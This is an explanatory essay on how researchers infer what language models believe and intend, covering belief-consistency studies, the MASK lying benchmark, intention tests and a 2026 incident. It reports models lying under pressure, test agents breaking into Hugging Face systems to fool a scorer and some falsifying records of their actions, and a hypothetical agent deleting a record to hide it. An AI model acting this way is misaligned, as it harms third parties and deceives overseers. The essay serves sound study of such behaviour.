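People interpret chatbots much as they interpret the hungry student. If Nora asks a chatbot about the afternoon and it advises her to take an umbrella, she may well conclude that it thinks it will rain. Chatbots run on language models, which produce text one word or part of a word at a time. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that developers first train a model to predict how text continues, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. When someone uses the model, it assigns a probability to each possible next word and the chatbot picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

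### A machine that cannot keep quiet

A language model does something when it produces a sentence, at least in the sense that a magnet does something when it attracts iron filings. The sentence may also be true or false. But neither fact shows that the model believes it. A display at a railway station does something when it shows the words "The 9.15 is not running today", and the words are true if there is no 9.15 that day, but nobody supposes that the display has beliefs about trains.

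In *Deciding to Believe* (1970), Bernard Williams imagined a machine that registers facts about its surroundings and prints sentences that express them, but can't hold a sentence back or print one in order to mislead. He thought it lacked something belief requires, because its internal state directly determines what it prints. What people assert depends on what they want as well as on what they believe, so someone who expects rain can keep quiet about it or say that it will stay dry.

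Having beliefs probably doesn't require being able to deceive. A dog can expect its dinner without being able to lie about it. The same expectation can lead the dog to run to its bowl if it is hungry or stay in its basket if it is ill, whereas the state inside Williams's machine leads only to a printed sentence. So perhaps what the machine lacks is a state that can combine with different aims to produce different behaviour.

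Language models are unlike Williams's machine in this respect. If Nora asks a chatbot whether it will rain and then asks it for an advertisement promising sunshine, it will probably do both. This doesn't show that the chatbot has beliefs, since someone could add a switch to Williams's machine that made it print the opposite of what it had registered. But it does make any beliefs harder to find, because a system that can write almost anything on request may not believe any particular sentence it writes. An observer has to look for something that explains many different outputs.

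### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, that would predict how a model answers many questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas:

- Kidney disease: does this patient, whose profile comes from a US national health survey, have chronic kidney disease?
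- Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf: is this player one, given what another player has seen so far?
- Survey experiments: did people in one condition give higher answers on average than people in the other?

They asked for 16 outputs per case. For three of them, the model had to say how likely the thing was by giving a probability, choosing a range of probabilities, or picking a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these came without further instructions, and the other 12 presented each of four choices in three ways. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. In another they offered a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In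 a third they said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.2, so the three prompts call for the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case has a number z between 0 and 1 on which all 16 answers depend. The stated probability varies around z. For each decision,

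odds of yes = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)ᵇ,

where the odds of a probability are the probability divided by one minus it. Here t is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and b, which must be positive, is how sharply its answers change around that threshold. Suppose t is 20% and b is 2. If z is 0.4, the model will say yes about 88% of the time, and if z is 0.1, about 16% of the time. With b at 0.5 the figures are 62% and 40%, so z tells an observer much less about what the model will do.

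Without restrictions like these, finding such a number would not be evidence of a belief. A model's 13 decisions can be written as digits after a decimal point, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, as in 0.1011001110100. The seventh decision can then be read from the seventh digit, and likewise for the others. But this number isn't a degree of belief in anything, since one can be constructed even for a model that answers at random. Requiring b to be positive rules this out, because a higher z must then make a yes more likely for every decision. Smolin and Wilder also inferred z from some answers and used it to predict others. The string of digits couldn't be used that way, because one has to know each answer before writing down its digit.

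The restrictions are assumptions about what a believer would do, like those that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer must make when interpreting behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's predictions hardly improved when they allowed two numbers per case, or a more flexible relation between z and the decisions, which suggests that the restrictions were not too strict to fit the models.

One number predicted the most capable models' answers well. The main score is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order; guessing would give 0.5. It was between 0.8 and 0.95 for these models and much lower for weaker ones. The predictions also accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the most capable models' answers. For the best models, they remained accurate for an area, or a way of presenting the decision, that was not used to fit the formula.

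A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive power, measured above chance. It predicted less well for weak models, whose answers also depended more on how Smolin and Wilder presented the decision. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was described differently. They may still have had stable degrees of belief, since a person who dislikes gambling would also need a higher z to bet, and the weak models' answers still rose and fell with z.

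One can explain part of these results without mentioning belief. A seventy-year-old with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy student, and any competent system will rank the two patients that way whichever question it gets. One could also predict a doctor's decisions fairly well from the estimates of another doctor she has never met, if both assessed the same patients. To show that z belongs to a particular believer, one has to find differences that the patients' details don't explain.

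### The model or the run

Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments provides some evidence of this kind. They took 30 cases in each area and had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five separate passages of reasoning about every case. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation within a case depended on which passage the model had written. For instance, the probabilities given after a passage focused on a patient's age might differ consistently from those given after a passage focused on his normal blood pressure.

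They also asked for all 16 outputs after each of 20 passages about the same case. Answers given after the same passage predicted one another better than they predicted answers given after a different passage, sometimes by a large margin. The patient was the same throughout, so his details can't explain the difference. But answers given after different passages still predicted one another to some extent.

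It is unclear whether the believer would be the model, which is the same for everyone who uses it, or a single run of the model together with the text it is given. If Nora and Tom each ask the same chatbot about the weather, and only Nora mentions that the barometer is falling, its answers may differ as two people's opinions would. The run seems the better choice for predicting what a chatbot will do next in a conversation, but an observer predicting how it will start a new one can rely only on the model.

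People also change their opinions as they think, and they remain the same people. But a person doesn't usually think the same matter through several times from the same starting point, reach differing opinions and hold them all at once in separate conversations. If a model does this, it will often be more accurate to say that most of its runs come to treat the patient as ill than to say that the model believes he is ill.

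### When stated confidence and action disagree

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between what models stated and what they did. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. They measured confidence in up to three ways: by asking the model to state it, by examining the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, and by repeating the question and checking how often the same answer recurred.

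| Test | What a consistent model would do | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on questions from a forecasting site | bet on the side that its own confidence favours at the given price | never did so more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did the opposite |
| Answering trivia with a reliable search tool | search more often when less confident | mostly showed a moderate tendency to do so, but some showed almost none |
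| Hearing that an answer is incorrect | keep the answer more often when more confident | showed a moderate tendency, strongest in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the bets. In a trial run with a fair coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amounts. The bets weren't random either, since a model usually bet on the same side when Pal and colleagues changed how much an extra dollar was supposed to matter to it.

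Unlike the confidence question, the betting prompt included the market's probability, which a sensible forecaster might learn from. Suppose a model gives an event a 45% chance and then sees that the market gives it 30%. It might reasonably lower its estimate to 35%, but it should still bet that the event will happen, because 35% is more than 30%. Moving part of the way towards the market therefore doesn't explain a bet on the other side. Small fluctuations in the model's estimate could explain it when that estimate was close to the market's to begin with.

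Good calibration didn't guarantee that models acted in line with their confidence either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Across the tests, calibration had an average correlation of only 0.17 with this consistency between confidence and action. Pal and colleagues think that the ways of measuring confidence are partly responsible, and that the models may also have no fixed level of confidence to act on. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. If a model's bets are steady but don't match its stated confidence, one could say that it acts against its beliefs, or that its bets reflect its beliefs and its statements don't.

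This doesn't refute Smolin and Wilder, who tested stronger models and required only that a model have a threshold, not that it apply the correct one. Their weaker models also responded to bets differently from other decisions. Still, no model appears in both studies, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement is due to better models and how much to different tests.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of stated beliefs that don't require knowing the model's preferences. In one conversation, they asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, they asked it to diagnose the condition in the same patient, rule it out or decline to decide.

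The first test is whether the stated probability contains everything about the patient's condition that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have the disease, but only 12 of the other 60 do, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. Someone who decided only on the basis of a 30% chance for every patient wouldn't have picked out the ones more likely to have the disease.

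The second test is whether decisions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. It matters because a system that states random numbers and decides at random will pass the first test. Yamin and colleagues proved that a system passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some near-rational agent that believes what it states. A near-rational agent tends to choose what is better by its own standards, with some randomness.

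The proof also assumes that the value of a diagnosis doesn't depend directly on any detail of the patient other than whether they are ill. Otherwise, one could explain any pattern of decisions by supposing that the system has suitable preferences, such as a liking for diagnosing heart disease in people over sixty. Yamin and colleagues admit that behaviour can't distinguish such a preference from a belief about older patients, and choose to count it as a belief.

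They tried this on four medical problems with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the first test, although most failures were small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The models did better on the second test, where only one of the 16 combinations, Llama on feverish children, had a result clearly in the wrong direction.

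The failures on the first test may partly arise because different runs of a model can reach different probabilities. A model that reasons afresh in each conversation may reach 25% in one and 35% in another. Its decision in one conversation would then add information to the probability it stated in the other, just as a second doctor's decision adds information to the first doctor's estimate, even if each run acted perfectly on its own belief. Passing both tests would not prove that a model reports its beliefs honestly, because a sophisticated enough system could deliberately misreport them and still pass.

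Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If a patient has a 50% chance of being a smoker, his chance of disease should be halfway between a smoker's and a non-smoker's. The models' probabilities often broke rules like this, even for models whose decisions matched their stated beliefs fairly well. This inconsistency is a fault in the beliefs, but people make the same mistake and still have beliefs.

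Models also make poor use of their confidence when deciding whether to answer. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering is worthwhile only when one is more than 90% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly kept answering when penalties were high, although they could have avoided heavy losses by acting on their stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used another test in which models could decline to answer, and concludes that stated confidence reflects how firmly a model is committed to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. If so, stated confidence may predict what a model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

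### Using beliefs to identify lies

To call a false statement a lie, one has to know that the speaker didn't believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a large test of honesty based on this principle. Earlier tests often counted a model as honest if its answers were true, which rewards knowledge. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception is honest but inaccurate, and a model that knows the truth is dishonest if it states something else.

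MASK has 1,500 examples in which a prompt puts the model under pressure to state a falsehood, for instance while writing publicity for an employer. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the fact calls for a yes or no. If the answers given without pressure agree, the researchers count them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they record that it has no belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. They built the intention to mislead into the design of the examples rather than testing for it each time.

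They reasonably define belief by consistency, because a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should both name Paris when asked and send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital. On this measure, larger models had consistent beliefs more often.

Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in about 27% of examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Grok 2 in 63%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. Another language model did most of the classifying, and its labels matched human labels in 86% of 150 sampled examples.

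Ren and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been honest. Its answers agreed with the researchers' verdicts in about 84% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could tell the statement was false. It is weaker evidence of lying, because an actor who has played Iago will also say off stage that his lines weren't true, even though he wasn't lying when he spoke them.

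### Role-play and beliefs that change with the prompt

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives role-play as one of its main objections to tests of this kind. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and the adrenaline in his veins, which suggests that it was writing a scene rather than trying to deceive anyone.

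In this part of MASK, the prompt provides the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these examples therefore have no neutral questions to establish what the model believes. MASK assumes that the model accepts the facts in the prompt. But if the model treats the prompt as fiction, it may not believe that the documents exist or that someone has stolen them.

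Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to come from real users. Most models found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real prompts, and larger, newer models were generally more doubtful. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt probably had, and it suggested AI safety researcher often for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. They point out that such questions may raise a suspicion that the model didn't have when it answered the President.

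Their other objection is that a prompt can change what a model believes. MASK's designers tried to avoid prompts that offer new evidence, but a prompt may change beliefs in less obvious ways. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept answering as Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. This didn't happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, and after a MASK prompt, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

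When a model gives one answer to a neutral question and another under pressure, there are at least three possible explanations: it may be lying, it may be playing a role, or the second prompt may have changed what it believes. Asking again within the second conversation won't always settle the matter, because a lying model may repeat the lie. The observer then has to rely on what the model does in other conversations, but that evidence helps only if the model's beliefs carry over between conversations, which is uncertain.

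Inferring beliefs from desires is also harder with language models than with animals. Anyone who sees a hungry dog run to a cupboard can guess what it expects to find there. Smith and colleagues observe that nobody is sure what drives, if any, a language model has. In a pure conversation, a model acts only by writing, so an observer can't catch it acting against its words as one might catch Leo ordering a tarpaulin. Models that also run programs or search the web give observers more evidence, though their behaviour can have many explanations too.

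These objections count more against some uses of MASK than others. If a company's chatbot puts a false figure in a press release, the figure will mislead readers whether or not the chatbot was playing a role, so a test that predicts this is useful. But someone who wants to know what the model believed can't tell from MASK's classification.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a language model's workings in much more detail than a brain's, and Herrmann and Levinstein think this should change how one looks for beliefs. Bets are a poor way to measure a model's beliefs because it can't spend its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read every number inside the model, change one, and run the same prompt again.

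A common method is to train a small separate program, called a probe, on the numbers that a model computes while processing a sentence. The probe never sees the sentence, and has to work out from those numbers alone whether the model represents it as true. But a probe that sorts true sentences from false ones may have found something else, such as whether the sentence is the kind of thing people often write. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. In outline, they are:

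- Accuracy: it mostly marks true sentences as true, at least on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about.
- Coherence: if it marks "it will rain" as true, it marks "it will not rain" as false.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as weather and history.
- Use: the model draws on it in producing its output.

The last standard is the most useful for distinguishing a belief from a mere trace of information. Suppose researchers find what seems to be a chatbot's representation that it will rain, and change it to represent rain as false. If the chatbot then stops recommending an umbrella, advises a user to water her garden and drops its warning about the picnic, the representation was functioning as a belief. If the only change is in how the chatbot completes the phrase "it will", the representation probably had a much narrower function.

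Such experiments could help with the cases that MASK can't settle. If the representation that the documents are missing stayed in place while Gemini assured the President that they were safe, that would be evidence that the prompt hadn't changed Gemini's beliefs. It wouldn't show whether Gemini was lying or acting, since an actor's beliefs don't change either. To check that a probe detects beliefs in difficult cases, researchers also need some where they already know what the model believes. They can try to create these by training a model on documents that all assert some invented fact. But as Smith and colleagues point out, they must then find out whether the model believes it, which is the original problem.

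### What the accounts of belief make of the evidence

Smolin and Wilder's results are most directly useful to interpretationists, who attribute beliefs to an agent when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. Capable models were predictable enough for this on the questions in the experiment. But the tests covered only single decisions about yes-or-no facts rather than behaviour as a whole, and the aims were mostly stated in the prompt. Smith and colleagues, who are interpretationists, think that outside such settings there may sometimes be no definite answer about what a model believes.

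Dispositionalists should reach a similar conclusion if they count only dispositions to act and reason. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply Stalnaker's definitions to language agents, which are language models combined with a memory and a way to plan. In one simulated town, an agent whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited other residents and asked what they would like to do there. It was disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about if its records of the town were true, which is roughly what Stalnaker's definitions require. Schwitzgebel's account also includes conscious experience, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that such an agent would be a borderline believer on that account if it had no experiences.

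A representationalist can accept all the behavioural results as evidence without treating any of them as conclusive. A large enough table of stored answers, like Block's, could reproduce every score that Smolin and Wilder report. Nobody thinks that language models are such tables, so their consistent answers to varied questions give us reason to expect that they compute something like an estimate and use it. Experiments on their internal workings are needed to find out whether they do. The agents in the simulated town are an easier case, since their programs store observations as English sentences and retrieve them when planning. This is about as close to a belief box as anyone has built, although, as with Andi's giraffes, it matters how the system uses what it stores.

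Some sceptics argue that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, and one result was creatures that keep track of what is true. Keeping track of what is true might likewise help a model predict text. This is a good reply to the general argument, but it shows only that models could have beliefs.

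As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a more careful sceptic can accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. People's bets and decisions usually match their stated opinions, and a model trained on what people write might reproduce that pattern without having opinions of its own. But to do so reliably for new patients and new games, it would need some way of keeping its answers about each case consistent. The sceptic then has to say what a belief has that this lacks. If the answer is a state that the model uses to work out what to write, researchers can look for one, but if it is conscious experience, these experiments provide no evidence either way.

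## Inferring intentions from behaviour

Knowing what an agent believes isn't enough to know what it is trying to do. For example, an observer who knew what Gemini believed couldn't tell from that alone whether it was lying to the President or playing a role. Intentions, like beliefs, are hard to infer from behaviour because the same behaviour can serve many goals.

### Intentions and plans

On Monday, Nora decides to take the 9.15 on Friday to visit her sister. Her intention may be firm or wavering, and she may abandon it or carry it out. Beliefs can also be firm or abandoned, but nobody carries out a belief. Her intention isn't true or false, because it is like a shopper's list of what to buy rather than a detective's record of what the shopper buys. It isn't probable either, although it may be probable that she will carry it out. Since she has reasons for it, it can be reasonable or foolish.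 Intentions can also be confused. If Leo intends to give his wife a surprise party and to let her choose the guests, it is unclear what he would have to do.

People sometimes do what they intended without carrying out the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it. An observer who knew his intention and saw him leave the house without eating would probably conclude, wrongly, that he had skipped breakfast intentionally.

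An intention isn't just a disposition to act. A smoker may be disposed to light a cigarette after dinner while firmly intending not to. An employee may intend to ask her manager for a rise even though she would lose her nerve if she met him.

Michael Bratman (1987) explains intentions by their role in planning. His *Two Faces of Intention* rejects the view that intending is just having certain desires and beliefs, because people often settle in advance what they will do. Nora might want to visit her sister more than anything else on Friday and still not have decided to go. Once she decides, she stops weighing the visit against other ways to spend the day, unless something new comes up. She starts working out how to get there, and she turns down a lunch in town because she can't do both.

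Such plans are useful because people can't think everything through at the last moment, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans can serve these purposes only if they fit together. If Nora intends to go and believes that she must buy a ticket to do so, it is irrational for her to keep both the intention and the belief without intending to buy one. Desires don't have to fit together, so she can sensibly want to be in two places at once.

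On Bratman's theory, part of intending to do something is being disposed to keep that intention without reconsidering it. A broad dispositionalist could therefore accept the theory and say that intending is a disposition to plan and reason as well as to act. The theory also explains why observers can often recognise an intention before the person carries it out. Someone who saw Nora buy a ticket, turn down lunch and look up visiting hours could be fairly sure what she intended before Friday came. But some plans need no preparation. If Nora planned to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, nobody could tell until then.

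### One action, many descriptions

In an example from Anscombe's *Intention*, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house. He is also moving his arm up and down and, because someone has poisoned the water, poisoning the people who live there. Like Owen's detour, this is one action with several descriptions. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is intentionally pumping water but not intentionally poisoning anyone. Davidson held that an action is something a person does that is "intentional under some description". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers share this view.

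Now suppose that the man finds out about the poison and keeps pumping because it is his job. He foresees the deaths but doesn't intend to harm anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts him as poisoning the household intentionally. We often say that people do something intentionally when they knowingly accept it as an effect of what they are trying to do.

A man who pumps only for his wages may be hardly less to blame than a murderer, but he will behave differently. If the household goes on holiday, he will pump as usual, while a man who wants to kill them will wait until they come back.

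### Testing for intended effects

To find out whether an agent intended an effect, one can ask whether it would still have acted if the action hadn't had that effect. The man who wants his wages would still have pumped if the water had harmed nobody, so he only foresaw the harm. The murderer wouldn't have pumped in that case, so he intended the harm.

This simple test fails when someone has more reasons than she needs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax. Suppose giving costs her 10 units and each benefit is worth 8, so no single benefit would be enough. Without the tax deduction she would still gain 16 − 10 = 6 by giving, so by the simple test she didn't intend to pay less tax. The same goes for the other two benefits, so she seems to have given her money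 away for no reason.

Ward and colleagues test for intention by imagining the effect added to an alternative action, rather than removed from the action the agent took. Roughly, an agent intended an effect if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it took, had that other action also been certain to produce the effect.

For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The garage is worth £10,000 to him and the insurer will pay £30,000, so he gains £20,000. If he were sure to get the payment anyway, he would gain £30,000 by leaving the garage alone, so he wouldn't light the fire. This shows that he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still light the fire to gain the £20,000, so the car's destruction was a side effect.

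The formal version concerns policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ another that it could have followed. Let EU be how good a policy is for the agent on average, according to the agent's own causal model of the world. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them),

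and no smaller set within Y satisfies the formula. For Bob, Y contains only the payment, and £20,000 is less than £30,000. For Alice, giving is worth 24 − 10 = 14. Keeping her money is worth 8 if she is sure of one benefit and 16 if she is sure of two. So any two benefits form a suitable set, and since each benefit belongs to such a pair, she intended all three. She also received the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about. Adding the newsletter to a set never helps to satisfy the formula, so she didn't intend to receive it.

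The full definition fixes outcomes only in circumstances where the agent's choice makes a difference. An app that recommends videos may intend to keep its user watching, but not on nights when he falls asleep with the app running. The definition also counts means as intended. If a robot can fetch coffee only by stopping people from switching it off, it intends to stop them.

The definition also handles a case philosophers have long discussed, because it uses the agent's own model. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

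### Applying the test to behaviour

Observers usually can't see an agent's causal model or measure how good an outcome is for it. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of their definition that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy after any such change, and if it prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better. The observer's causal model must also match the agent's.

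They apply this version to agents that play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for it to go to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it. On levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the two agents would probably have behaved much the same.

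A thermostat also passes the test, since it turns on the heating but wouldn't do so if the room were sure to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. They consider this version more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They also define only the intention with which an agent acts, so passing the test doesn't show that a system plans for the future, as Nora does.

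It can also be hard to distinguish an intention from a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining gets it outside. If it whines the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical, a learned habit is more likely. They raise the same question about a language model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning them, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to evade the penalty, but Smith and colleagues would expect a habit because the training was so narrow.

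With language models, the observer can often guarantee an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. Ward and colleagues posed as a user who thought he was having a heart attack and asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get him to seek help.

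The same method gave a misleading result when GPT-4 was asked to translate a French text explaining how to make an explosive. GPT-4 translated the text, but refused when told that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Because it changed its behaviour once the user was sure to have the knowledge, the method implied that it had intended him to acquire it.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise the pedestrian. Or it may have known all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They allow that the test may be right if the second explanation is correct. That seems too generous, because on both explanations GPT-4 refused because the user named the explosive, not because he already had the knowledge.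 The added sentence guaranteed the outcome, but it also named the explosive. A better experiment would include a prompt that named the explosive without claiming that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, its refusal in the original experiment would be no evidence that it had intended to teach him.

### The deleted file

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's disk and deletes a file containing the only record of a payment. It deleted the file intentionally, but whether it intentionally destroyed the record depends on what it believed. It may have mistaken the file for a duplicate and wanted only to save space, or it may have known there was no other copy and wanted the record gone. Each explanation combines a belief with an aim, and an observer can't work out one while ignoring the other. For example, if the agent took the file for a duplicate, it wasn't trying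 to destroy the record by deleting it.

Some philosophers see an even closer connection, because they think intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. As Paul Grice noticed, it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". This oddity may have another explanation, but if these philosophers are right, one can't ascribe any intention without also ascribing a belief.

There is a third possibility, in which the agent knew that the file was the only copy and didn't care. It wanted the space, and losing the record was a foreseen effect. Further observations could separate the three, assuming that the agent deletes duplicates only to save space:

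| What the observer changes or sees | It took the file for a duplicate | It knew, but wanted the space | It wanted the record gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells it in advance that there is no other copy | keeps the file | deletes it | deletes it |
| The file no longer resembles any other | keeps the file | deletes it | deletes it |
| The disk has plenty of room | keeps the file | keeps the file | deletes it |
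| It later comes across a backup | leaves the backup | leaves the backup, unless it needs more space | deletes the backup too |

How much an observation proves also depends on how common each explanation is. For simplicity, we can leave out the agent that didn't care and assume that deletions by mistake are 50 times as common as deletions meant to hide something. If a mistaken agent would delete the backup 1% of the time and an agent with something to hide would do so 90% of the time, seeing the agent delete the backup multiplies the odds of concealment by 90, from 1:50 to 90:50. That is a probability of about 64%, so although the behaviour is highly suspicious, there is still about a 36% chance that the agent made a mistake.

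Observers can often restart an AI agent from the same point and change one detail, which they can't do with an employee. But an agent that wanted the record gone might keep the file if it suspected a test. A warning that there is no other copy could make it suspect one, whereas extra disk space probably wouldn't.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks, some of them impossible, from a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

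The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records, though METR thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

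These motives make sense only given a false belief. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had set up no such check. Someone who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed, would have struggled to explain why they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some of their intentions also seem to have been confused, since METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

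METR's conclusion implies that many of the agents wouldn't have joined the attack if they had already known how the scorer worked. The investigators couldn't test this because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved. They found that one leading agent seemed to lose interest after other agents failed to find a link between Hugging Face and the test, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

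METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had no time to check the classifications of motives in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. The finding that most of these agents were interested in the scorer is still fairly secure, because it would hold even if many of the 97 were misclassified, and most of the agents' messages just before the attack were about ways to trick the scorer. The division into main motives is much less reliable.

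### Written reasoning as evidence

METR's evidence about motive came largely from the agents' chains of thought, the text they wrote before acting. A sentence such as "we need to find out how the scorer works" may be a plan that the model then follows, or a commentary on a process that would have gone the same way without it. If the model works out its next steps from the sentence, the sentence does much of what an intention does on Bratman's theory. Researchers can investigate whether the model uses the sentence this way by changing it and letting the model continue.

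Researchers can also compare a model's written reasoning with its behaviour. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", to write out its reasoning, and to assume that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once he had, it moved on to "banana". Its reasoning and its behaviour both suggest that it intended him to say "monkey" as a means of getting him to say "banana".

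The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about cheating. At least a fifth of those METR studied were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, yet they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR isn't sure why, but one explanation it considers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which may have left the models unconcerned about a scorer reading them. If so, written reasoning may be good evidence of what these models intend but poor evidence of what differently trained models intend. In 2025, Smith and colleagues similarly considered it sound to identify deception from the written reasoning of current models, but thought that this might not be enough for future ones.

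Even candid reasoning can be hard to interpret. The agents wrote in shorthand, and METR marks several phrases the investigators couldn't understand. Readers can check little of this themselves, because OpenAI let METR publish only thirty passages word for word.

What an agent writes is stronger evidence about its aims than what it leaves out. When an agent writes that it wants to trick the scorer and then tries to, both are hard to explain unless it had that aim. METR's searches found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to escape detection by humans, as opposed to automatic checks. Perhaps few of them had that aim. But an agent could have had it without writing it down, and METR warns that its searches may have missed much clearer examples.
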